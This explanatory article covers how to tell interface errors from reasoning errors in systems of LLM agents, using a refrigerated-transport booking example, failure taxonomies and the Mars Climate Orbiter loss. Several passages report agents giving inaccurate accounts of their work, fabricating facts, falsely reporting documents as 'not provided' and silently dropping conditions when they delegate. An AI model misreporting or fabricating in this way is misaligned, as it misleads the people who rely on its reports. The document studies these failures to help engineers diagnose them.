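# Interface errors and reasoning errors in systems of AI agents: telling them apart and preventing them

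## What agents send one another and where errors can enter

A multi-agent system divides a task among several AI agents, programs that pursue a goal with little human supervision and pass instructions and results to one another. Organisations have begun to build such systems for work that crosses departments. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, describe an agent that processes new employees and has to coordinate with one agent that provides computer access and another that sets up pay. When such a system produces a wrong result, the cause may be an interface error, in which part of a message was lost or changed between two agents. It may also be a reasoning error, in which the message arrived intact but the receiving agent drew the wrong conclusion from it. The two kinds of error need different repairs, and telling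 them apart requires knowing the route a message takes.

### Agents, harnesses and handoffs

A large language model is a neural network trained on vast quantities of text to predict the next word. On its own, it only turns text into more text. An agent is a model combined with software that lets it act. Reid and colleagues call this software scaffolding, which translates the model's output into actions, feeds observations back to the model, gives it access to outside tools and manages memory. It is also called the harness, the code that assembles the model's context, parses its output, runs its tool calls and routes its messages.

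The context is the text that the model receives for one step of its work. It usually contains standing instructions, the task, earlier messages and the results of tool calls, and it has a maximum length. The model can use only this text and what it learned in training, so if the harness leaves a condition out of the context, the model works without that condition.

A handoff is the transfer of a task, or of partial results, from one agent to another. Its importance depends on the system's layout. In one common layout, a central agent splits up a task and gives the pieces to specialised delegates. Reid and colleagues note that these delegates generally cannot see the whole task. A delegate that cannot see the whole task cannot check a doubtful instruction against the original request.

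### The transport example

In a constructed example, a user asks for refrigerated transport of 12 sensors of 1.5 kg each, below 8 °C, for at most 900 euros including 20% tax. Three agents work in a chain. The intake agent turns the request into a task description, the sourcing agent collects offers from carriers and picks one, and the ordering agent checks that offer against the user's conditions and books it. The sourcing agent passes on an offer of 850 euros before tax, and the ordering agent books it. With tax, the transport costs 850 × 1.20 = 1,020 euros, which is 120 euros over the limit. An offer could have cost at most 750 euros before tax to meet the limit.

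In version A, the ordering agent never received the words "including tax". Its context contains a limit of 900 euros and an offer of 850, so the offer appears to be within the limit. In version B, the agent's context contains the full condition, but the agent compares 850 with 900 without adding the tax. The carrier, price and order are the same in both versions, so it is impossible to tell from the order alone which one happened.

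The two versions still need different repairs. In version B the model had all the information it needed. A more capable model may get the comparison right, and so may an instruction to calculate the price with tax first, or a few lines of code that do the multiplication. In version A a more capable ordering model would receive the same incomplete text. It might reply with a question about whether the limit includes tax, or happen to treat the limit as including tax, but it can't get the condition from a message that omits it, so somebody has to repair the message. A team that confuses the two errors either pays for a better model and keeps the defect, or rewrites a message that had nothing wrong with it.

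### The path of a message

Between the sourcing agent and the ordering agent a message passes through eight stages, and the tax condition can disappear at most of them.

1. The sender's content is what the sourcing agent holds before it writes anything: the user's conditions as they reached it, the carriers' offers and its own choice among them. If the tax condition is already missing at this point, the search has to move upstream.
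2. Wording is the sourcing model's work. It usually condenses, and a summary that turns "at most 900 euros including 20% tax" into "budget 900 euros" has raised the permitted net price from 750 to 900 euros.
3. Encoding puts the wording into a structure that programs can handle. In the protocol that Mao, Keung and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Engineering Multi-Agent LLMs*, propose for agents that develop software, a message consists of a sender, a receiver and a payload, and the payload is a list of objects of declared kinds, such as code or a review log. A form with a field for the price limit and none for its tax basis cuts the words off even if the model wrote them.
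4. Transport carries the encoded message to the other agent. Mao and colleagues build on Google's Agent-to-Agent protocol, in which agents call one another over HTTP, the protocol of the web, and write their messages in JSON-RPC, a standard text format for asking another program to run a procedure. A message can arrive late, twice, at the wrong agent or not at all.
5. Parsing is the reverse of encoding. The ordering agent's harness reads the structure and extracts the fields it expects. If the sender added a field for the tax basis and the parser does not know that field, it may skip it without any notice.
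6. Truncation shortens what remains, because the context has a maximum length. A harness that cuts from the end removes the user's conditions if they stand last.
7. The receiver's context is the finished text, with the message set among instructions, tool descriptions and earlier exchanges. It is a definite string of characters, and a harness can record it.
8. Inference is what the ordering model produces from that text: the comparison of prices, the conclusion that the offer fits and the call to the booking tool.

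The interface between two agents consists of the wording, encoding, transport, parsing and truncation of what is sent, and it ends at the receiver's context. An interface error is a difference between the text in that context and what the sender should have passed on, if the difference matters for the task. A reasoning error is a wrong inference or choice that an agent makes despite receiving adequate content. Mistakes already in the sender's content also fall outside this interface, and can come from the sender's bad reasoning or from an earlier handoff.

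Errors in wording a message are interface errors because they leave the receiver with less information than it needs, however capable it is. An omission can look like a reasoning error because a language model writes the message. A better model can still help prevent these errors, but only if it writes better messages.

A message can arrive intact and still cause a failure, as an illustration by Reid and colleagues shows. During a power outage, an agent that manages the grid reports to an agent that writes public announcements that a substation is "stable". The grid agent means that the substation is out of immediate danger but still fragile and not ready for a full load. The announcement agent takes "stable" to mean "repaired" and tells residents to use power as usual, and the surge in demand causes a second blackout. Reid and colleagues attribute the failure to a semantic gap, not an error.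 Under the definitions above, it is an interface error, because the text that the announcement agent received lacked the fact it needed, that the substation could not carry a full load.

Reid and colleagues group several other mishaps under communication failure: agents that ignore each other, forget what another agent wrote, or treat a prohibition as an instruction. In these cases the text may have arrived complete, which would make the mishap a reasoning error. They use words like "forget" for outputs that one would associate with planning or reasoning in a human, without claiming that a human-like process produces them. Saying that the ordering agent "forgot" the tax in version B means that its context included the tax but its comparison left it out.

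### Faults, errors and failures

Engineers who study dependable computing, the design of systems whose service people can justifiably trust, distinguish between failures, errors and faults, terms that everyday language treats as interchangeable. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a system's service as the behaviour its users perceive. A failure is the event in which the delivered service departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error. This definition of a fault suits diagnosis because an investigator can observe an order and a recorded context but has to argue for a cause.

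Applied to the transport example, with one possible cause filled in for each version, the terms come out as follows.

| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Fault | The message form has no field for the tax basis | The ordering model does not reliably apply a tax condition |
| Error | The context gives the limit as 900 euros, without "including tax" | The context is complete, but the comparison sets a net price against a limit that includes tax |
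| Failure | An order that costs 1,020 euros | An order that costs 1,020 euros |

A fault does not always produce an error, and an error does not always cause a failure. If the sourcing agent had found an offer of 700 euros net, the price with tax would have been 840 euros and the order would have been correct, even though the same two words were missing from the message. A run that ends well is therefore weak evidence that its messages were sound.

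Avižienis and colleagues also describe how errors spread from one component to another. Suppose that component B receives a service from component A. When an error inside A reaches the boundary where A delivers its service, A fails. This failure is an external fault for B and causes an error in B, but the system as a whole has not yet failed. In a chain of agents, this sequence can repeat at every handoff, with each agent's failure becoming an external fault for the next agent. Where the failure occurred therefore depends on where one draws the system's boundary.

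They add that an external fault does harm only if the receiving component already has a weakness that lets it in, which they call a vulnerability. The ordering agent in version A had one because it books without checking whether a price limit includes tax. A check would have stopped the order, but it would not have supplied the missing words, so the message would still have needed repair.

### The precedent in software engineering

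Software engineers were counting interface faults separately decades before language models. Perry and Evangelist first reported on such faults in a large software system in 1985 and completed the analysis in an update, *An Empirical Study of Software Interface Faults*. *Software Faults in Evolving a Large, Real-Time System* (Perry and Stieg, 1992) reports that they found interface faults to be 68% of all faults in a large real-time system. It also cites a study of a medium-sized system by Basili and Perricone, in which interface faults were the largest class, at 39%. The gap between these figures is a reason not to apply either to systems of agents. The systems differed, and the share depends on how broadly the category is defined; Perry and Stieg complain that some earlier studies defined it narrowly.

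Their own survey, which asked developers at AT&T about faults that testing had uncovered in one release of a system of at least a million lines of code, suggests that some interface faults take longer to fix than logic errors. Among the design and coding faults, 27% of those that developers attributed to badly structured or incomprehensible interfaces took six days or more to fix, compared with 4% of slips in low-level logic, such as a loop that does not end properly. Developers named formal interface specifications as the best safeguard for 18% of these interface faults, compared with 7.2% of all the faults in this part of the survey. The developers answered from memory between one and nine months after the fix, and management did not allow the researchers to verify the answers. Still, the results support keeping the two kinds of fault apart.

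Mao and colleagues extend the precedent to language models, counting insufficient interface specification among three classic engineering deficiencies behind the failures of agent teams. They use the term for messages that lack typed formats or a defined semantic structure. However, researchers do not yet use the vocabulary consistently. In *Analyzing the Effects of Bugs on Software Interfaces*, Natella, Winter and colleagues study how bugs inside a component cause errors at its interface. In their usage, an interface error originates inside the component, not in the exchange.

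### When the message is in natural language

In conventional software, a defective message is often easy to detect. If a required field is missing, the parser rejects the message and the program stops. Avižienis and colleagues would class this as a signalled failure, and they call a system fail-halt if, to an acceptable extent, it fails only by halting. Conventional software can also fail silently. A strict format catches a missing field, but a weight in pounds passes unnoticed through a field for kilograms as long as it is a number.

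A language model has no such point of rejection. It can turn a price limit into a fluent, well-formed order whether or not the tax basis is stated. Reid and colleagues write that agents may invent the details that an ambiguous message leaves out, and that they typically accept a flawed input where a human colleague would query it. In one of their hypothetical cases, a forecasting agent misreads 10.5 thousand units in a chart as 105 thousand. The purchasing agent then orders material for 105,000 units, the planning agent rearranges the factory and the logistics agent books lorries. The interfaces worked correctly in this case, since the purchasing agent received the forecasting agent's figure unchanged, and the cascade started with an error in reading the chart.

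An agent's ability to fill gaps can also produce a correct result from a defective message, which makes the defect harder to diagnose. If the message gives a limit of 900 euros without mentioning tax, an ordering agent may assume that tax is included, perhaps because another document in its context treats budgets that way, and correctly decline the offer of 850 euros net. Because a model's output involves random sampling, the same context can lead to that decision in one run and to the order for 1,020 euros in the next. Avižienis and colleagues call faults that one cannot trigger at will "elusive" or "soft". In a system of agents, it is easy to blame such a fault on an erratic model, even when every run began with the same incomplete message.

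## Deciding whether an error is an interface error or a reasoning error

To classify an error, an investigator traces one piece of information from the agent that had it to the agent that needed it. The investigator first writes down what the receiving agent needed to know to decide correctly. In the transport example, the ordering agent needed to know that the price limit was 900 euros and that this included 20% tax. It helps to do this before reading how the run ended, because almost any missing detail can look essential once the outcome is known.

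### Five questions in order

1. Was the needed content available to the sender? The answer is in the sending agent's context, which includes the results of its tool calls. If the content is missing there, this handoff did not lose it. The investigator then repeats the questions one handoff earlier, and at the start of the chain looks at the user's request.
2. Did the sender send it? The investigator reads the message as the sending model wrote it, before any program changed it. If the content is missing, the error is an interface error in the wording, or in the decision to send nothing.
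3. Did it reach the receiver's context intact? The investigator compares the message as written with the text in the receiving model's context. A difference that matters for the task is an interface error in encoding, transport, parsing or truncation.
4. Was the receiver's context adequate for the decision? A useful test is whether a careful person who knows the receiver's role, and has only this text, could decide correctly. If that person would have to guess, there is an interface error even though every word arrived.
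5. Was the decision wrong all the same? A wrong decision from an adequate context is a reasoning error. If the context was adequate and the decision right, the cause lies elsewhere, for instance in a booking tool that ordered something different from what the agent requested.

The table gives the answers to the questions for both versions of the transport example. For version A, we assume that the sourcing model wrote the full condition and that the message form had no field for the tax basis.

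| Question | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Available to the sender? | Yes | Yes |
| Sent? | Yes, the model wrote "including 20% tax" | Yes |
| Intact in the receiver's context? | No, the form cut off the tax basis | Yes |
| Adequate for the decision? | No, the text gives no tax basis for the limit | Yes |
| Decision wrong all the same? | No, 850 is below the only limit in the text | Yes, the agent compared a net price with a limit that includes tax |
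| Result | Interface error in encoding | Reasoning error |

If the sourcing model had shortened the condition to "budget 900 euros", its message would already have lacked the tax basis. The repair would then start with the sourcing agent's instructions, because a new field in the form would stay empty unless the model filled it.

The question about adequacy covers the ordering agent's whole context, so its answer can overturn the previous finding. Suppose the agent's standing instructions say that all budgets include tax. The message still lost two words, but the agent had the same information from its instructions, so the loss did not matter for the task. Booking the offer of 850 euros net would then be a reasoning error.

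Adequacy is also the question on which two investigators are most likely to disagree. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, use almost the same dividing line in a study of 95 failed runs from six multi-agent systems. They classify the origin of a failure as a wrong decision if the choice was wrong even though the information was adequate. They arranged this and their other kinds of origin in a short decision tree because annotators in a trial on 20 runs had disagreed about which kind applied.

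### When the sender writes a bad summary

A poor summary counts as an interface error even though the sender's own reasoning produced it. The investigator should record where the content was lost, so that the team can see which handoff to repair, and how it was lost, so that they can see whether to change the sender's instructions, message form or model.

Some of a sender's mistakes are reasoning errors, though. The investigator should compare content the sender only had to relay, such as the user's price limit, with the text the sender received, and content it had to produce, such as its choice of carrier, with the result it reached. If the sourcing agent misreads "including tax" as "before tax" and passes that on, the ordering agent has a false version of the user's condition, and the handoff contains an interface error. If the sourcing agent picks a carrier without refrigeration and reports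 its choice accurately, the message is sound and the error is in the agent's reasoning. The misread sales chart in the previous section is also a reasoning error, because the forecasting agent had to produce a figure and the purchasing agent received that figure unchanged.

In 10 of their 95 runs, Wang and colleagues traced the failure to the point where a manager agent briefed its team. The manager garbled the task description or substituted a different one, so the agents that answered never received the real question. All ten runs came from CaptainAgent, a system in which a manager assembles a group of experts with named roles.

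Smaller changes to a condition are harder to notice. Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, recorded more than 2,500 runs in which each agent acted for a different person or organisation and held private documents. When these agents delegated part of a task, they often dropped, narrowed or broadened conditions such as price ceilings, caps on renewals and approval requirements. The new instruction can still be complete and sensible, so an investigator will find the change only by comparing that instruction with the one the delegating agent received.

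### When nobody sends a message

Sometimes there is no message to compare. At each step, an agent may act on its own, yield to another agent, or send information to a particular recipient. *Communication Boundary Failures in Multi-Agent Language Models*, a paper from the ICML 2026 machine learning conference, concerns runs in which this choice is wrong "even when the eventual text is fluent and schema-valid". Every message in such a run passes a format check, because the error is in the agents' choice of which messages to send.

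The paper lists five ways this can happen. To illustrate them, suppose the sourcing agent learns that the chosen carrier charges extra for night delivery.

- In a generic-informativeness false negative, the agent withholds the surcharge because it scores low on a general measure of how informative a message is, although the ordering agent's decision depends on it.
- In proposal or shortlist loss, the surcharge never enters the short list of messages that the agent considers sending.
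- In context aliasing, the sourcing agent's own context looks the same whether or not the ordering agent already has the information, so the agent cannot tell which case it is in.
- In relevance–value confusion, the agent treats whatever concerns the recipient as worth sending, and may send the carrier's opening hours when only the surcharge would change the order.
- In wording leakage, two phrasings that a parser treats as equivalent lead to different behaviour later on.

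The evidence for these five failures comes from small synthetic cases built to trigger each one and from existing controlled experiments. It shows that the failures can happen and how to recognise them in a trace, but not how common they are in working systems. The proposed repair separates deciding whether to send a message from writing it. The system first weighs the message's value against the downsides of sending it, and then a model puts the chosen content into words.

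To classify an unsent message, an investigator has to establish which agent, if either, should have acted. If the sourcing agent's instructions required it to report surcharges, or its context showed that the ordering agent needed to know about them, the omission is an interface error on the sender's side. If the sourcing agent had no reason to know that anyone needed the information, the investigator should check whether the ordering agent had both a sign that something was missing and a way to ask for it. If it did, its failure to ask is a reasoning error. If neither agent had any reason to act, the omission is an interface error caused by the system's design, and only a change to the design will prevent it.

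In one run that Shekkizhar and colleagues describe, an agent working on an antitrust matter reported that it had not reviewed an expert report and a data file because they were "not provided". Other agents in its directory held both documents. The agent could have looked them up and sent them a message but did not, so its conclusion that the documents were unavailable was a reasoning error.

However, the easiest way to fix this reasoning error may be to change the text of the task. Shekkizhar and colleagues found that agents with full access to a directory often contacted nobody, and that the best predictor of contact was whether the task explicitly named the documents that other agents held. They also warn that an outside observer cannot tell a false "not provided" from deliberate deception without records of what happened in each agent's environment, so the messages alone are not enough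 to classify such a case.

### When the receiver should have asked

An ambiguous message can contain an interface error and also lead to a reasoning error, depending on whether the receiver's context gave any sign of the ambiguity and whether the receiver could ask about it.

In version A, suppose the ordering agent's context contains "limit 900 euros" and "offer 850 euros before tax". Only the offer is marked as before tax, so a careful reader would notice that the two figures may not be comparable. If the agent can send a question back but books without asking, the investigator should record an interface error for the missing words and a reasoning error for the failure to ask. If the context contains only "limit 900 euros" and "offer 850 euros", the agent has much less reason to stop and ask. If the message contains the false statement "limit 900 euros before tax", the wording is unambiguous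 and the investigator should record only an interface error.

Published labels tend not to show this double origin. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) lists failure to ask for clarification among the 14 failure modes in MAST, its taxonomy of multi-agent failures. Wang and colleagues assigned the MAST labels to their own runs and compared them with the origins they had found. Of the 12 runs with this label, five began with a faulty handoff, two with a defective brief and four with a wrong decision. In at least seven, the trouble had started before any agent failed to ask. Instructing the agents to ask more questions would not fix those handoffs and briefs.

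Being able to ask does help agents that know they lack something. In *Communication and Verification in LLM Agents towards Collaboration under Information Asymmetry* (Peng, Ma and colleagues, 2025), pairs of agents sorted objects into bins, and each agent had half of the placement rules. In one condition the agents could volunteer rules but not ask for them. In another they could ask, and could share a rule only in reply. The agents that could ask generally solved more games, which Peng and colleagues explain by saying that volunteered rules were often redundant or irrelevant to the partner.

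The result has limited bearing on handoffs. Most of the models in the experiment were small and had been trained by the researchers for the game, and the game made it clear that each player had only some of the rules. An agent that receives a fluent but incomplete handoff may have no sign that anything is missing. Letting the receiver ask questions is therefore a useful backup, but it does not replace a complete message.

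### Two causes in one run

A run can contain both an interface error and an unrelated reasoning error. Suppose that in version A the ordering agent received the condition "below 8 °C" intact but booked a vehicle that keeps its cargo at 10 °C. The order now breaks two of the user's conditions. If the team stops investigating after it finds the missing tax basis and repairs the message form, it will get an order within budget, but the sensors will still travel too warm. The investigator should therefore go through the five questions once for each violated condition and classify each error separately.

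Such runs are common in the Villanova University study by Wang and colleagues. In 34 of the 95 runs (36%), they recorded a second, causally independent fault that also contributed to the failure. A later passage gives 26 (27%), apparently because it counts separately eight runs in which the second fault was in the harness.

Independence matters here because most errors in a failed run are consequences of earlier ones. The booking in version A was wrong, but it followed from the incomplete text, so counting it as a second cause would make the model look worse than it was. It is also possible to miss an independent error. The ordering model might have ignored the tax basis even if it had received it, and only a rerun with a corrected message can show whether it would have.

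Finding a reasoning error in a failed run also doesn't prove that the error caused the failure. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) studied debates in which several agents answer the same question, read one another's answers and revise their own, usually over at most five rounds. They derived their taxonomy from 3,211 failed debates and compared failed debates with 500 successful ones. Reasoning errors appeared in 35% of the debates in each group, so in this setting finding one does little to explain why a debate failed. Coordination errors appeared in 53% of failed debates and 14% of successful ones.

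The second comparison does not support the conclusion that interfaces matter more than reasoning. Pitre and colleagues use "coordination" mainly for moderators and supervisors that choose badly or fail to settle a conflict. When a moderator selects a wrong answer, the debate fails almost by definition, so part of the gap comes from what the label covers.

The two groups were also annotated differently. The annotating model's instructions for failed debates stated that something had gone wrong, while those for successful debates left out the outcome. Communication errors were more frequent in successful debates (34.6%) than in failed ones (18.4%). Pitre and colleagues attribute this mostly to minor issues that the model flagged only under the instructions for successful debates, so they interpret only large gaps between the groups.

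### Where published taxonomies draw the line

Several taxonomies of agent failures have a category that sounds like interface errors, but none of these categories matches the definition used here. MAST has three broad categories. Across 1,642 traces, Cemri and colleagues attribute 44.2% of failures to system design issues, 32.3% to inter-agent misalignment and 23.5% to task verification. A separate count of 210 traces in the same paper gives different shares.

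Inter-agent misalignment includes withheld information, which is an interface error if the receiver needed it, and reasoning-action mismatch, in which an agent's action departs from its own stated reasoning. Reasoning-action mismatch can happen inside a single agent that has everything it needs, and it makes up 13.2% of all failures in the count. Without it, inter-agent misalignment falls to 19.1% of all failures, which still includes agents that failed to ask. Disobeying the task specification is in the system design category, although an agent that disobeys an instruction in its context has made a reasoning error.

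Pitre and colleagues' communication category covers how agents deliberate, meaning whether they contribute, challenge weak arguments and revise their positions. Only 456 of the 3,211 failed debates have any label from this category, and only 29 have the label for information that one agent held but did not communicate clearly. The debate design makes such losses unlikely because, from the second round on, each agent's context contained the other agents' previous answers, confidence scores and explanations. The system therefore did not depend on one agent to summarise a task for the next.

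Two of the taxonomies count format errors as reasoning errors. Pitre and colleagues include violations of a required output format in that category, along with mistakes in units. *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) divides errors into reasoning, system execution, and planning and coordination. Its reasoning category includes badly formatted output, such as a tool call in invalid JSON, because a model generated it. Four human annotators found 841 errors in the 148 *TRAIL* traces, and 353 of these (42%) were formatting errors or failures to follow instructions. Under the procedure above, badly formatted output that damages a message to another agent is an interface error, regardless of what generated it.

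That share partly reflects how Deshpande and colleagues produced the traces. For the software repair tasks, they used a single agent and added constraints, such as limits on output length, to provoke errors. Those conditions were bound to make ignored instructions and formatting mistakes common. Information could be lost between agents only in the other part of the data, where a manager agent directed a search agent.

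Wang and colleagues come closest to distinguishing interface errors from reasoning errors, because they looked for the earliest fault that led to each failure. They traced the failures to the following kinds of fault.

| Kind of origin | Share of 95 runs | Nearest class under the five questions |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decision despite adequate information | 42% | Reasoning error |
| Fabricated fact, result or argument | 26% | Usually a reasoning error |
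| Misread or dropped observation | 11% | Reasoning error |
| Coordination: faulty handoff | 8% | Interface error |
| Interface: faulty tool | 7% | Neither, unless the tool carries messages between agents |
| Defective brief | 4% | Depends on who wrote the brief |
| External system | 1% | Neither |

The word "interface" is misleading here, because Wang and colleagues use it for faults in tools and put handoffs between agents under "coordination". Decisions, fabrications and misread observations account for 75 of the 95 runs, or 79%. Interface errors may still have caused some of the fabrications. An agent that invents a delivery date has fabricated a fact, but it may have done so because the sending agent had the date in its context and left it out of the message.

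These shares also rest on weak annotation. A separate instance of Claude, Anthropic's language model, read the trace of each run and filled in its record. Wang and colleagues have no figure for agreement between human annotators, and they write that they would not be surprised if a human check changed some of the labels for the kind of origin, which were the hardest part of the protocol. By contrast, Pitre and colleagues had three people annotate each of 200 failed debates. On the broad categories, the automatic labels scored 0.91 against the reconciled human labels, where 1 is perfect.

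Even a reliable label may describe only the symptom. Wang and colleagues assigned the MAST label "incorrect verification" to 44 runs, in which a check had approved something it should have rejected. Of these failures, 16 began with a wrong decision, 16 with a fabrication, 6 with a corrupted handoff, 4 with a misread observation and 2 with a defective brief. After a corrupted handoff, a verifier may correctly confirm that an answer solves the task the verifier was given, even though the user asked for something else. A stricter verifier with the same task description would also approve it. Cemri and colleagues likewise note of MAST that similar symptoms can have different root causes.

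### Why estimates of interface errors differ

These studies do not yield a single percentage for interface errors. The next table compares a narrow count with a broad count for three of the studies. The broad counts add labels that cover interface errors along with other things.

| Study | Unit | Narrow count | Broad count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Failed runs, by main origin | 8%: faulty handoffs | 20%: also defective briefs and faulty tools |
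| Pitre and colleagues | Failed debates that carry a label | 0.9%: poor information sharing | At most 25.5%: also three mixed labels |
| Cemri and colleagues | Labelled failures | 19.1%: inter-agent misalignment without reasoning-action mismatch | 32.3%: all inter-agent misalignment |

The choice of labels matters most for the debates. One of the mixed labels applies to 300 debates and covers evidence that agents either ignored or did not share. An agent makes a reasoning error if it ignores evidence in its context, but if it never received the evidence, the error is in the interface. The count combines these two cases. The other two labels cover 393 debates with problems of roles or access to context and 98 in which agents interpreted the task differently. The 25.5% would be correct only if all these cases were interface errors and no debate carried two of the labels.

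The studies also count in different units. Wang and colleagues chose one main origin for each run, so their shares add up to 100% and an interface error isn't counted if they chose an earlier fault instead. Pitre and colleagues allowed several labels per debate, so their shares add up to far more than 100%. Cemri and colleagues calculated shares of all the failures they labelled, so a run with many failures counts for more than a run with one. Counts drawn from developers' issue trackers include only the problems that somebody noticed and reported.

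Even with the same labels and the same unit, the measured failure rate can depend heavily on a system's design. In the sample of Wang and colleagues, 20% of the CaptainAgent runs failed at the outset because the manager gave its team the wrong task. None of the runs of Magentic-One, a system in which a central agent directs specialists for web pages, files and code, failed at that point. An average of the two rates would be wrong for both systems, so a team that wants to know how often its own interfaces fail has to examine a sample of its own runs. The sample should include some successful runs, because a condition can be lost from a message without spoiling the result.

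## Finding format mismatches

A format mismatch occurs when the sender and receiver make different assumptions about a message's syntax, its structure, the type or unit of a value, or the meaning of a field. Programs usually catch syntax errors but rarely detect misinterpreted fields, so a log without error messages is weak evidence that two agents interpret a message the same way.

### Four levels of disagreement

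Agents often exchange JSON, a text format that represents data as named fields with values. The receiving harness may check each message against a schema, which lists the fields a message must have and their types. In the table, the sourcing agent from the transport example tells the ordering agent the shipment's weight.

| Level | What arrives | What the receiver does | What the log shows |
|---|---|---|---|
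| Syntax | `{"weight": 18` with no closing brace | Rejects the message, or asks the sender for a new one | A parse error, perhaps followed by a repeated model call |
| Structure | `"mass": 18`, where the receiver expects `"weight"` | Rejects the message, or ignores the field and uses a default | A validation error, or an empty or default value |
| Type and unit | `"weight": "18 kg"` as text, or 18 in an unstated unit | Coerces the text into a number, or assumes a unit | A difference between the raw and the parsed value, or nothing |
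| Field meaning | `"weight": 18` without packaging, where the receiver expects the gross weight | Guesses | Nothing until a later result looks wrong |

*Understanding Issues, Causes and Solutions in Open-Source LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Rehman, Kashif and colleagues, 2026) collected problems that developers reported on public issue trackers. One user of CrewAI, a framework for building teams of agents, found stray code marks at the end of the agents' output, which can make a strict parser fail. Another user reported a type mismatch in which a manager agent passed a dictionary (a set of named values) to a tool that expected plain text. Google's Agent Development Kit labelled one agent's responses as user input, and the agents that read them misinterpreted the context. A schema would have accepted this label because "user" is a permitted value.

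Coercion can destroy information without raising an error. A harness that turns "18 kg" into 18 discards the unit, and one that reads the German-style figure "1.020" as a decimal turns 1,020 euros into 1.02. An investigator can see this only if the log keeps both the original message and the parsed version.

A language model can fill gaps, so it will probably interpret a field correctly even if it is renamed from "weight" to "mass". The same ability lets it supply a unit that nobody stated.

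### A weight without a unit

The 12 sensors weigh 1.5 kg each, so the sourcing agent sends "weight: 18", meaning kilograms. The ordering agent works with an American carrier's forms and assumes pounds. A pound is about 0.454 kg, so the ordering agent plans for 18 × 0.454 = 8.2 kg, less than half the real weight. The schema requires a positive number, and 18 is one, so the message passes.

To catch this mismatch, the check needs a weight from another source that states its unit, such as the manufacturer's data sheet. A plausibility limit would not help much, because 8.2 kg is an ordinary weight for a parcel. Recalculating the total from the same message would not help either, since 12 × 1.5 is 18 in any unit. Passing a quantity through a loop of agents that convert it, before the system goes into use, can also expose the mismatch.

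After a failure, the ratio between the two values can help identify the mismatch. A factor of 2.2 suggests kilograms and pounds, a factor of 100 suggests euros and cents, and a factor of 1.2 in the transport example suggests tax. To classify the error, the investigator checks whether the unit appears anywhere in the receiver's context, including its standing instructions.

### Mars Climate Orbiter

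NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter in September 1999 because of a mismatch of units. The spacecraft regularly fired its thrusters to slow the flywheels that controlled its orientation, and the firings pushed it slightly off its path. A program on the ground wrote the strength of each firing into a file that navigators used to calculate the trajectory. According to NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999), the interface specification required newton-seconds, but the program wrote pound-seconds. One pound-second is 4.45 newton-seconds, so the navigation software underestimated the effect of the firings by that factor.

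The file also had visible errors. Several format errors and incorrect data on the spacecraft's orientation kept the navigators from using it for the first four months of the flight. Engineers fixed these problems by April 1999, and within a week the navigators noticed that the data underestimated the firings. The visible errors had delayed this discovery, and repairing the format put the wrong numbers into the calculation.

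The navigators did not find the cause in time. They measured the craft's motion from shifts in its radio signal, which show only movement along the line to Earth, and most of the thrust acted across that line. They raised the conflicts in the data by email instead of through the formal anomaly procedure. The planned lowest altitude over Mars was 226 km. Their estimate fell to between 150 and 170 km in the final week, and to as little as 110 km in the final hour. The craft could survive down to 80 km, but a later calculation with corrected units put its lowest altitude at 57 km.

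Two checks might have prevented the loss. One was to compare the ground software's results with the spacecraft's own calculations of the velocity changes. The spacecraft used the right units and sent these calculations to Earth, but the navigators did not know this until long after launch. The other was an end-to-end test of the ground software, and NASA found no sign that one had been done. The specification was sound, so the sender was clearly at fault. In the weight example, no specification names a unit, so each agent can claim to have followed the rules.

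### What developers' reports show

Rehman and colleagues narrowed 22,848 closed issues from 21 open-source projects to 944 that concerned multi-agent systems. Communication issues made up 2.6% of these, including 12 message format errors and 6 connection issues, such as network failures. The largest category, orchestration and execution, made up 22.0%.

The 2.6% figure leaves out some format faults that developers reported. Rehman and colleagues list 12 cases of "message format mismatch" under model issues and 10 of "interface type mismatch" under compatibility issues. Adding these to the 12 message format errors gives 34 reports of format faults, or 3.6% of the 944, although some of the added cases arose between an agent and a model provider's service. The researchers classify the CrewAI dictionary as a tool issue in one passage and as an orchestration issue in another. They also recorded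 only the first problem in each report and could extract causes for only 57.2% of the issues.

The filtering may also have removed many relevant issues. Two of the researchers judged 102 of 500 randomly sampled issues relevant, about 20%, but the final 944 are only 4% of the full set.

Issue trackers show what visible faults look like and how developers repair them. They can't show how often messages go wrong, because they don't record the messages that went right. They also miss most silent faults. A parse error often points to the code that failed, but a user who receives a badly planned shipment may blame the model and report nothing.

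An experiment can reveal silent faults because the researchers know which messages they damaged. In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) introduced faults into messages between agents in a study of more than 29,000 runs. Among 8,335 failures with complete detection records, 20.7% gave no immediate signal of failure. When only part of a message's content arrived, the share was 76.2%. Such a message can be valid JSON and still lack the evidence a checking agent needs. The researchers chose which faults to introduce, so the contrast with partial messages is more informative than the overall 20.7%, which is not an estimate for working systems.

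### How constrained decoding works

Developers can prevent syntax errors while the model is writing. At each step, a language model gives every possible next token, a word or part of a word, a probability. Constrained decoding removes every token that would break the required format and rescales the rest:

p′(t) = p(t) / Z for each permitted token t, and p′(t) = 0 for all others

Here Z is the total probability of the permitted tokens. Suppose the sourcing model has just written the field name "weight". It gives probability 0.6 to a quotation mark, which would begin the text "18 kg"; 0.3 to the number 18; and 0.1 to 39, which would begin the same weight in pounds. The schema requires a number, so the software removes the quotation mark, which leaves Z at 0.4 and raises the probability of 18 to 0.3 / 0.4 = 0.75. The field is now certain to contain a number, but the constraint has removed the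 only option that included the unit.

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, prove that the method cannot lower expected accuracy if the prompt, the expected format and the model's preceding reasoning stay the same and the format permits the correct answer. The probability of the correct answer is then its original probability divided by the product of the Z values at each step. That product is at most 1, so the probability cannot fall.

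The last condition can fail in a badly designed interface. If the ordering agent may answer only "book" or "reject", it cannot ask whether the limit includes tax. The proof also does not cover cases where the model must reason inside the format.

### Whether a required format harms reasoning

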